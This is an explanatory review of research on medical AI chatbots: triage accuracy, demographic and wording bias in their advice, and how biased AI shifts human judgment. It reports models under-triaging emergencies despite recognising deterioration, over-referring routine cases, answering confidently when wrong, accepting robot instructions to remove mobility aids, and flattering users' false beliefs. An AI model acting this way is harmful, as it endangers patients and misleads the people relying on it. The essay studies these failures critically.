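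Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes how a team tested ChatGPT Health's advice on how urgently to seek care. The team wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, and three physicians set the correct urgency for each one using guidelines from 56 medical societies. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. The team ran each case in 16 variations, for a total of 960 answers. The variations changed the patient's race or gender, introduced someone who played down the symptoms, or added an obstacle such as a lack of insurance or transportation.

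ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency. It was right in 48% of emergencies and apparently in only 35% of non-urgent cases, where the only possible mistake is recommending too much care. Ramaswamy said it performed well on strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation yet still advised waiting.

OpenAI designed the product to show a warning that directs users at high risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line. Perhaps the most alarming result of the test was that this warning appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

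The widely reported 52% figure is much weaker than it looks because it comes from only four of the 60 cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the data the Mount Sinai team had released and found that these four were the only cases with the emergency department as the single accepted answer. They cover two diseases, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that mostly affects people with type 1 diabetes). Each disease appears once with measurements such as lab values and once with symptoms alone.

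ChatGPT Health answered 16 variations of each of four cases. Its advice was not urgent enough in 28 of the 32 answers about asthma but only 5 of the 32 about ketoacidosis, or 33 of 64 overall. These figures exclude the strokes and allergic reactions that it handled well.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also objected to the format of the Mount Sinai prompt, which required the model to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. In a first experiment, they wrote their own asthma case and gave it to each model 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they answered in their own words, all three recommended emergency care all 25 times. Two Claude models did so every time in both formats.

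A second, better experiment did not support what the first had seemed to prove, that the letters caused the failures, or the claim in an earlier version of the reply that natural conversation "rescues" the models. The researchers ran Mount Sinai's 60 cases on six models and changed one element at a time. They used either the original wording or a version that gave the same facts in a patient's voice, and asked for either a letter or a free answer. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then converted the free answers into letters.

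| Wording and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The most natural format, a patient's message with a free answer, had the worst score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept this and withdraw their earlier claim, but they point out that every under-triaged free answer on the four emergencies was only one level less urgent than it should have been. For ketoacidosis without lab values, a typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scoring models rated only the main recommendation,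 so they recorded this as care within 24 to 48 hours. A physician reviewed a small sample of the answers and considered most of them safe.

That seems too generous, because a conditional plan is safe only if the patient notices the condition and acts on it. Bean's participants often failed to pick out the right part of much simpler answers, and someone with ketoacidosis may also be confused or vomiting. A follow-up message could help, and most of these answers seemed to be written with one in mind, but neither the original test nor the reply allowed the conversation to continue.

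The six models also did badly on the asthma case without measurements in every format. They sent that patient to the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, and in none when they answered a patient's message freely. The reviewing physician thought the emergency label was too strict for someone who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, but the three physicians at Mount Sinai had judged the case an emergency. If they were right, the weakness is real and current models also have it.

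The reply is also limited because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was not available in Australia, where they work. In the released data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies in their basic versions, while about half of its answers across all 16 variations were not urgent enough. Four cases are too few to explain the difference. One possibility is that added details, such as a friend saying it's probably nothing, made the advice less urgent. Real patients also hear such remarks from friends.

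The 52% is therefore not a valid estimate of how many emergencies ChatGPT Health misses. It is better evidence of a specific problem with worsening asthma, a common disease in children. OpenAI has changed its models several times since the test, so even that problem needs to be retested.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric cases are harder in one respect, because often no blood test or heart rate shows how urgent they are. A person in a manic episode may ask a chatbot for help with a business plan and not think they are ill. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 cases, which ranged from routine problems to emergencies and included suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and drug use. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a psychiatrist checked them all. Another model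 turned each case into a message from the affected person or someone close to them.

The models missed 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 1.8% to 15.9%. They missed 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the rating clinicians considered emergencies. In all 23 misses, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their explanations often described the person as deteriorating badly, but justified the delay by the absence of a familiar sign of emergency, such as an active intention to die.

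Each model also rated its confidence, and the rating was high for all 23 misses and for 95.6% of answers overall. A confident tone therefore gives users almost no information about whether it is safe to wait.

Of the models' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case required. The models did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, which they classified correctly only 19.6% of the time. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more often, so part of the difference between models probably comes from how cautiously their developers tuned them. Too much caution is also harmful. It fills emergency departments, and a teenager who is told to go to the hospital after mentioning a bad week may decide not to mention the next one.

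The psychiatric test's miss rate of 5.5% is much lower than Mount Sinai's 52%, but the two tests used different cases. The psychiatric test was also easier in that its messages, which had a median length of 564 words, contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. Few people in a crisis write messages that long and complete. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the underlying models, not the consumer products built on them. Two members of the team work for Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot, and the lead author is a contractor there.

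The product clearly matters. Weilnhammer and colleagues mention that OpenEvidence, the tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai test.

### One poisoning and one rescue

All of these experiments used imagined emergencies. Reports of real patients are rarer and less systematic, but they include cases that no tester had thought of. The best-known, published in 2025, concerns a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts that he wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace it. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself, replacing salt with sodium bromide for three months.

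Bromide builds up in the body and disturbs the nervous system. The man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape. Doctors held him under a psychiatric order. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in the hospital.

The case shows that this kind of harm can happen and suggests how. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so the statement he read may have been true, but not of food. A check for false statements might therefore have missed the problem. His education did not protect him and may have given him the confidence to try the substitution.

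A single case can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked a similar question and came to no harm. It also can't show that the chatbot was necessary for the harm, since a man determined to avoid chloride might have found the same idea on a website. The case is mainly useful as a warning to developers, who can now test what their models say when someone asks for a substitute for a food or medicine. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake, although their answers left out other things.

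The same limits apply to reports of good outcomes. TechRadar's *ChatGPT may have helped save a man having a stroke* describes a family who nearly let a father sleep through a stroke and credit ChatGPT with stopping them. Strokes need fast treatment, so the advice may have saved his life or his speech, though a search for his symptoms might have done the same. Medical journals publish unusual poisonings and news sites publish rescues, but neither covers people who receive mediocre advice and recover anyway.

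### Evidence that chatbots help

Trials with comparison groups give better evidence of benefits. One promising use is preparing for a doctor's appointment, where the doctor can still correct mistakes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 866 conversations with 802 American adults in the Google Health app. Some participants used a chatbot with minimal instructions. Others used a version of the same model that asked about their situation, explained what to expect and helped them list questions for the doctor.

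Among those who answered a survey afterward, 73.8% of the people who used the structured version felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians who did not know which version they were reading also rated the structured conversations as more complete, and rated both versions highly for safety. The clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' ratings, so a patient's satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the preparation.

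The study had no group that prepared without AI, and it excluded pregnant women and people with known mental health disorders. Fewer than one in seven of the 5,960 people who enrolled ended up in the analysis, and those who stayed were probably keener on the tool than the average patient.

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* describes the first randomized trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. The chatbot reduced participants' symptoms, and they felt about as strong a bond with it as patients usually feel with a human therapist. A randomized trial is stronger evidence than a survey of satisfied users. But this chatbot was built for therapy, unlike the general chatbots that most young people use when they are unhappy, and a strong bond could be a disadvantage if the advice is bad.

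*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues, who compared what patients intended to do before using an AI symptom checker, what they intended afterward, and what care they actually received. The tool reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. Many symptom checkers follow fixed medical rules and do not generate free text, so the finding may not apply to chatbots. Few studies in this field measure actual behavior. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, reports that experiments on self-diagnosis mostly recorded what people said they would do. In those experiments, people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a doctor's, which may limit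 both the harm and the benefit of that advice.

Studies with children and parents have found some clear gains, though often with programs simpler than language models. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* reviews several of them. Parents who used a rule-based chatbot about dental care reported that their children brushed their teeth better, and a chatbot for teenagers about sugary drinks was associated with a 60% drop in weekly sugar intake. In a randomized trial, an AI chatbot about the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which can cause cancer, produced 3.85 times as many confirmed or scheduled vaccinations as usual care.

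The review also describes a chatbot that encouraged young gay and bisexual men to take HIV-prevention drugs. It led to fewer appointments and less use of the drugs than outreach through their peers did.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots in Chronic Disease Care* found better knowledge and self-management among people with long-term illnesses, but little effect on clinical measurements. In one small study, children with asthma learned to use their inhalers better, although many dropped out and there was no comparison group. Teaching a child to use an inhaler is also much safer than judging whether an attack needs hospital treatment. The vaccination and toothbrushing programs were similarly narrow, and someone could check their content in advance. A parent who asks a general chatbot about a sick child needs it to judge an unfamiliar case from an incomplete description, and none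 of these studies tested that.

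## Do models answer differently depending on who the patient or child is?

A model can give two people with identical symptoms different advice because one works at a bank and the other is homeless. Researchers have found such differences for race, sex, sexuality and income, and even for spelling and tone. The differences range from tiny to very large. It is often hard to tell which are unfair, because a patient's background sometimes affects which conditions are likely and what care would help.

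### How a counterfactual test works

Researchers study this question with a *counterfactual test*. They write a case, change one detail such as the patient's income, keep every other word the same, and check whether the model's answer changes. Records of real conversations can't settle the question, because if a chatbot recommended fewer scans to poor patients than to rich ones, the two groups might have had different symptoms.

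Suppose they write 1,000 imaginary cases of abdominal pain and submit each one twice, once with a high-income patient and once with a low-income patient. The model recommends a CT scan in 400 of the high-income versions and 340 of the low-income versions. The rates are 40% and 34%, so the gap is 6 percentage points. The pairs of answers might break down like this:

| | Low-income version: scan | Low-income version: no scan |
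|---|---|---|
| High-income version: scan | 310 | 90 |
| High-income version: no scan | 30 | 570 |

The answer changed in 120 of the 1,000 pairs, or 12%. That is twice the 6-point gap, because 30 of the changes favored the low-income patient and offset 30 of the 90 that favored the other patient.

Models generate their words partly at random, so some answers would flip even if the researchers submitted the same text twice, but these flips should go in each direction about equally often. A standard check, McNemar's test, compares the 90 flips in one direction with the 30 in the other: (90 − 30)²/(90 + 30) = 30. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so a value of 30 almost certainly means that the income label affected the answers.

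The result still wouldn't show whether the rich patients got too many scans or the poor patients too few. To find out, the researchers would need a version of each case without a label, as well as doctors' judgment of the right answer.

### Emergency cases with 32 backgrounds

A 2025 study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine was the largest test of this kind when it appeared. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeated each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients.

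Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. The baseline is what the cases medically required, not how often the models recommended assessments for heterosexual patients. The figure may therefore reflect both a general tendency to recommend too many assessments and an additional tendency to recommend them for these groups.

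An earlier and smaller version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), makes the second problem easier to see. It used 500 cases and compared each labeled version with an unlabeled version of the same case. GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was homeless, and 40.6% more likely if the patient was a transgender man. These gaps are large but far smaller than sixfold. Labels had much less effect on whether a model rated a case as urgent. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences, of about 3%.

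An unnecessary assessment can also distract from the real problem. If a transgender teenager asks about stomach pain and the answer turns to mental health, it may leave out the possibility of appendicitis, which needs urgent treatment.

Labels don't always work against the same group. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave three Chinese models 19 cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. In 11 of the cases, at least one of these changes significantly altered how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred, but mostly no group was consistently worse off. An average over all 19 cases could have hidden much of this inconsistency, just as the 6-point gap in the example hid half of the flips. However, the models referred poor, uninsured and ethnic minority patients elsewhere more often.

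### Cases that could be more than one illness

Patient labels affect a model's diagnosis more when the symptoms are ambiguous. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 short cases and submitted them to ten models. Half described unmistakable anorexia, and the models diagnosed it almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the other half, which were ambiguous, the models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of answers about White patients, 62% of answers about Black patients and 71% of answers about Latino patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients.

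Black patients received a depression diagnosis at 2.5 times the rate of White patients, and Latino patients at 2.9 times the rate. The paper's summary describes Black patients as over 6 times more likely than White patients to receive the diagnosis, and Latino patients as over 9 times more likely, but those figures are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of rates.

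The format of the test probably enlarged the gaps too. The models had to name one diagnosis and nothing else. A model that gave depression a 51% probability and anorexia 49% for one patient, and the reverse for another, would name different illnesses for the two, although its estimates differed by only two points. A chatbot that mentioned both possibilities might give the two patients almost the same advice. McCalla and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that some intake and triage systems require a single category.

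It is also unclear which patients got the worse answer. In the ambiguous case that the paper prints in full, the patient has little appetite, has withdrawn from other people and denies any preoccupation with food or weight. This description fits depression at least as well as anorexia. The test is therefore good evidence that a label can change a diagnosis, but not that Black and Latino patients were misdiagnosed more often. If a patient does have anorexia, a diagnosis of depression could be dangerous, because someone who gets help only for low mood may continue to starve.

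The models never diagnosed depression in 720 answers about White women, so they must have diagnosed it in about half of the answers about White men. This result needs checking, because ten models from five companies would rarely agree so completely. Several of the models were also old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the sizes of these gaps shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

### When is a difference justified?

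Doctors also consider a patient's background, and often they should. Sickle cell disease is much more common among people of African descent. A homeless man with pneumonia may need a hospital bed when a man with a home and family could recover there. In the 2024 version of the Mount Sinai study, the largest increases in recommended admissions were for homeless patients, and some of that may be medically justified. Omar's team concluded in the final study that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences as large as the main ones it found. That conclusion is about the size of the differences, and doesn't mean every difference was an error.

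In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) submitted 78 prompts to seven chatbots three times each, for 1,638 answers. Most prompts described two ten-year-olds who differed in one respect, stated that "all other conditions are equal" and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. When both children had an added risk factor, such as poor sleep, the chatbots judged the low-income child to be at higher risk than the high-income child in 40 of 42 decisions. Six of the seven also judged the Black child to be at higher risk than the White child on most topics.

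These answers match real statistics. Wang and colleagues accept that the link between poverty and childhood obesity is among the most reliable findings in the field, and in American surveys, obesity rates are higher among Black and Hispanic children than among White children. Whether the answers are biased depends on how one reads "all other conditions are equal". Suppose that 25% of poor children and 10% of rich children become obese. Someone who knows only the two children's family income should choose the poor child as more likely to become obese. But if the children also have the same weight, diet, sleep, parents and neighborhood, most of the reasons for the difference no longer apply, and their risks should be nearly equal. The prompts stated that all other conditions were equal but didn't describe most of them, so either answer is defensible.

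The question also pushed the chatbots toward choosing one child. Wang and colleagues counted "equal" as a valid answer, but "which child" suggests that one is at higher risk. The comparison also didn't test whether either child would receive worse advice. A chatbot could correctly state that poverty raises the risk of obesity and still help both families equally well. A stronger test would fully describe one child per prompt, change only the family's income, and compare the recommendations.

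The results for urban and rural children are better evidence of a problem. Claude and Qwen chose the rural child on all six topics, while DeepSeek chose the urban child on four, so they can't all be right. Giving both children the same additional risk factor also changed the decision in 52.4% of these comparisons, although a shared factor is a poor reason to change the ranking.

Researchers can separate bias from real differences in risk by testing models on cases where the right answer is the same for everyone. In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) described a patient with repeated seizures either as a male banker from Texas or as an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes and a bad smell. Six leading models of late 2025 gave the expected diagnosis of epilepsy in 58% of answers about the man and 13% about the woman.

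Part of the gap could reflect a real difference in risk, because the two descriptions differed in sex as well as origin, income and hygiene, and seizures with a psychological cause are more common in women. The second case had a clearer answer, because a patient who still has seizures on medication needs a change of treatment whoever they are. The models recommended a change in 63% of answers about a rich man and 38% of answers about a poor woman.

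Researchers can also ask doctors about the altered cases. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, changed either the patient's gender or the tone of the message, and had ten physicians and five models decide whether the patient could stay at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same for both versions. In these cases, the change in the text was probably not medically important, so it would not justify a change in a model's answer.

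On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points when the text changed, and the accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, fell by 1.3. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 12.5 points on whether the patient needed a visit and 19.5 on tests and referrals. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, partly because of how the researchers selected the cases.

A serious weakness of using doctors as the standard is that they have prejudices too. If doctors and a model both take women's pain less seriously than men's, the model's biased answers will be marked correct. Guidelines and patients' later diagnoses are better standards where they exist.

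### Spelling, tone and a patient's own words

Gourabathina's study used physicians' judgments to compare the effect of who the patient is with the effect of how the patient writes. For GPT-4o and two other models, the patient's tone mattered more than their gender. Across all cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original texts (91.7% versus 90.5%), but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient used colorful, emotional language.

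A year earlier, in *The Medium is the Message*, the same group (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness when they altered patients' messages in ways that should make no medical difference. They used typing errors and extra spaces to represent people with limited English or little experience with computers, and hesitant wording to represent people with health anxiety. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that these changes made four models 7% to 9% more likely to recommend managing the problem at home. The models also made about 7% more errors for women, even after the researchers removed every explicit reference to gender.

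In the 2026 study, by contrast, most models recommended more care than the physicians did. The two studies used different sets of models and different medical standards, so it isn't clear which way a current chatbot would err. Both found that wording can change the advice. As Gourabathina told MIT News, failing to recommend a necessary visit is much more harmful than recommending an unnecessary one.

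Larger changes in wording can cause a model to make factual errors. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a model to retell the cases in 1,000 medical exam questions in three ways. One version used clinical language. The other two were in the patient's voice, one talking about money and work and the other about family and tradition. Twelve small open models answered 36.5% of the clinical versions and 46.2% of the patients' versions wrongly, which is 26% more errors.

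One of the cases describes a man with Pick's disease, a form of dementia. Given the clinical text, which states that he has no hallucinations, 8 of 11 models chose the right disease. In the version written in his own words, he tells the doctor, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". Given this version, 8 of 11 models chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. They apparently responded to the mention of phantoms without taking the word "not" into account.

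The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones and often contained extra details, so the manner of speaking may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy. But in 84 cases the retelling also included the complete original text, and the models were still 6.8 points less accurate than on the clinical version, which missing facts can't explain. The models were much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, which may handle patients' wording better.

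None of these studies looked at how children write. A 12-year-old's message about a headache is likely to contain typing errors, slang and exaggeration all at once, so children's writing is an obvious thing to test next.

### Disability

Most counterfactual tests vary race, sex or income. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) also included disability in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They tested several highly rated language models on robot tasks such as choosing a facial expression, deciding how close to stand to someone, rescuing people and helping at home. The models labeled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". They also accepted instructions to take away people's mobility aids.

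A counterfactual test can miss the problem with the instructions about mobility aids. A robot that moves any object on request treats everyone the same, but losing a walking stick is a minor nuisance to one person and leaves another unable to reach the bathroom. Azeem and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, and they judged the models' answers rather than the behavior of finished robots in real homes. Their results are a reason to test each robot before it enters a care home, but they can't show how often a current robot would do harm.

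Some failures happen before the language model is involved. Azeem and colleagues cite earlier audits in which the software that social robots use to detect people was more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A robot that fails to detect a child can't adjust its behavior to the child's needs.

Giving the same answer regardless of a person's disability can be a mistake. A teacher might ask a chatbot for a behavior plan for a nine-year-old who shouts and leaves his seat. If the boy is autistic, the plan should probably change, perhaps by adding a quiet place where he can recover from noise. It should not become more punitive, and it should not change because his name suggests that he is Black. A test that only counted changes would classify the most helpful plan as biased, so people who know about autism would have to judge whether each change helps the child.

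### What reduces the gaps

A 2025 review of earlier research, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, concluded that better prompts and debiasing algorithms showed promise. More recent results are mixed. The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore irrelevant details. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases in the large Mount Sinai study.

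Bhansali and colleagues tried a similar instruction on their epilepsy cases. The average gap between the rich man and the poor woman fell from 45 to 27 percentage points for diagnosis, and from 25 to 8 for treatment. In the diagnostic case, Gemini 3 Pro went from 70% correct for the man and 0% for the woman to 100% for both, and GPT-5.2's gap also disappeared. The average diagnostic gap for the other four models barely changed, from 42.5 to 40 points. One of those four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, went from being right about the woman in 30% of its answers to never being right about her. Each model gave only ten answers per version, so the individual results are rough, but a developer can't assume that an instruction that works on one model will work on another.

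A small gap also doesn't guarantee good answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had no diagnostic gap before the instruction because it never gave the expected diagnosis to either patient. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking narrowed the gap by 14%, but almost entirely because the models became less accurate on the clinical versions.

Leaving out the patient's race, sex or income may not stop a model from answering differently, and it would remove facts that sometimes matter. The models in the MIT study still made more errors for women after the researchers deleted the gender cues, so they were probably reacting to something else in the messages.

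Developers can also train a model not to make certain comparisons. Of the seven chatbots in the obesity study, only ChatGPT called the Black and White children's risks equal on all six topics. Wang and colleagues suggest that its training may have led it to avoid racial comparisons. It still chose the low-income child on five of the six topics. If Wang and colleagues are right, training can remove one kind of unequal answer and leave another. Such training could also stop a chatbot from telling a family or a health official about a real difference in risk.

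The most effective remedy in Singh's experiment was to have the model rewrite the patient's story as a plain clinical summary, then answer from the summary alone. This cut the gap from 9.8 to 4.7 points and made the answers to the patients' versions 3.9 points more accurate. The same models that had misread the patients could usually restate what they meant, but the summaries sometimes included plausible details that the patient had never mentioned. A chatbot could show the patient the summary and ask for corrections before giving advice, although a young child or a confused adult might not notice the errors.

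## Can a model strengthen its users' prejudices and false beliefs?

A model's unequal answers can also influence how readers judge later cases. A school nurse who sees a chatbot suggest depression for one group of pupils and anorexia for another may start to expect the same pattern. Experiments show that biased software can shift people's judgment in this way, although many of these experiments did not use language models. The evidence that models strengthen false beliefs in people with mental illness consists mainly of a plausible mechanism, simulated conversations and individual cases.

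Researchers can measure both forms of bias amplification as a change in a gap:

amplification from data to model = gap in the model's answers − gap in its training data

amplification from model to person = gap in the person's judgments after use − gap before use

Suppose doctors referred 50% of men and 45% of women with the same symptoms, and a model trained on their records refers 55% of men and 40% of women. The gap has grown from 5 points to 15, so the amplification from data to model is 10 points. If a nurse's gap rises from 2 points to 6 after a month of using the model, the amplification from model to person is 4 points. A model that kept the doctors' 5-point gap would show no amplification from data to model, but it could still make a fairer nurse more biased.

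### One round of the loop, in numbers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) measured both forms in experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, so an unbiased person would answer "more sad" 50% of the time. The participants gave that answer 53.08% of the time.

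The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces, half of them sad. It answered "more sad" 65.33% of the time. The bias had grown from about 3 percentage points in the training data to about 15 in the program's answers.

Next, 50 new people did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. Their first answers were now "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.44% in the last block of trials, increases of about 6 and 11.5 points. They had carried the program's tendency over to faces on which they had not yet seen its answer, so they were not simply copying it.

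Glickman and Sharot call this a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They did not train a second program on the new group's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would keep growing. The new group had almost no bias just before interacting with the program, so the program gave these people a bias instead of strengthening one they already had.

Participants who saw other people's answers did not become measurably more biased over time. They changed their own answers in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% among participants who saw the program's answers. Part of the difference came from how the answers were labelled. When the researchers presented the program's answers as a person's, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55.28% in the last block. When they presented human answers as a program's, the share rose to 54.6%. People seem to learn more from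 a source they believe to be a computer, which is worrying if the computer is wrong.

The program exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. Glickman and Sharot showed this by training it on four sets of labels:

| Labels used for training | Labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the program's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True averages | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
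| True averages, with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random labels, slightly more of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, the faces contain no information about the label, so the most accurate strategy is to answer "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. The program did this. The participants' answers were between the two extremes, so the program relied partly on the faces and partly on the overall tendency.

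Something similar could happen in a medical model when symptoms are ambiguous and doctors disagree. Some of the largest gaps between patients described in the previous section occurred in such cases. But a language model's choice of words is partly random, so it could instead reproduce a 53-to-47 split without exaggerating it.

### Accurate software improves judgment

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was drifting to the right. One algorithm overstated the figure by 25 points on average. While working with it, people overestimated by 2.66 points, compared with 0.62 before. While working with an accurate algorithm, they reduced their average error from 15.03 points to 13.48. They again gave their own estimates before seeing the algorithm's, so they had learned to see the dots slightly better or worse.

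Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users to report when a system has misled them.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85% of the time. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, looked at some of these pictures for a second and a half at a time, and chose again. The share who chose White men rose from 32.36% to 38.20%. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, it fell slightly, from 28.42% to 27.28%.

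Nobody knows how long these shifts last, because Glickman and Sharot measured them in the same session. None of their main experiments used a language model.

### Advice that reverses a stereotype

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, did use one in two of their four experiments. A total of 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and picked words to describe their characters. Earlier raters had scored each word by how strongly they associated it with men or women. The researchers measured each participant's stereotyping as the gap between the average scores of the words they chose for men and for women. Everyone first did the task alone, and every group showed a clear gap.

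Participants then received advice that they believed came from an AI. In the first two experiments, the advice was two highlighted words that the researchers had chosen in advance. In the other two, it was a short description written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had told to include particular character traits. When the advice followed gender stereotypes, the gap between the words participants chose for men and for women widened. When it contradicted them, the gap reversed, and participants chose more "masculine" words for women than for men.

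In the second experiment, stereotyped advice was more persuasive than advice against the stereotype. Participants' choices showed 46% of the bias in stereotyped advice, but only 29% of the bias in advice against the stereotype. People mainly resisted "feminine" words for men. With GPT-3.5's written descriptions, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The fluent descriptions seem to have made advice against the stereotype more acceptable.

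Allan and colleagues are too hopeful in seeing the reversal as encouraging for efforts to reduce prejudice, because calling every woman assertive and every man gentle is as baseless as the stereotype. More usefully, neutral descriptions eliminated the gap in the third experiment, but it remained in the fourth, when GPT-3.5 had more freedom in its wording.

The advice also stayed on the screen while people chose, so the experiments show that people follow biased suggestions but can't show that their own views changed. Glickman and Sharot's experiments can show that. GPT-3.5 had written its texts beforehand, so no one had a conversation with it.

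A hiring experiment found the same readiness to follow advice. In HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 528 Americans screened equally qualified applicants for 16 jobs, including nurse practitioner. Without AI or with neutral AI, they chose white and non-white men at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, they favored whichever group the AI favored. When the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. The recommendations were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how biased real hiring tools are.

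*Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports the opposite effect in randomized trials where 2,500 people evaluated information with neutral or politically slanted versions of GPT-4o. The slanted versions made people more engaged and less biased in their evaluations than the neutral ones did, especially when the slant opposed the person's own views, but people trusted them less. Readers may be warier of an obvious political slant than of a subtle preference for one group of applicants. Disagreement also seems to help people think, and chatbots often disagree too little.

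### How agreement can feed a false belief

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the human ratings used in the second stage of training. People tend to prefer information that supports what they already think, so raters give higher marks to answers that agree with them. The ratings measure what pleases someone in the moment, which is a poor guide to what is good for them over months. Training for warmth can have a similar effect. In a study the paper cites, models trained to be more empathetic became more likely to support conspiracy theories and users' mistaken beliefs.

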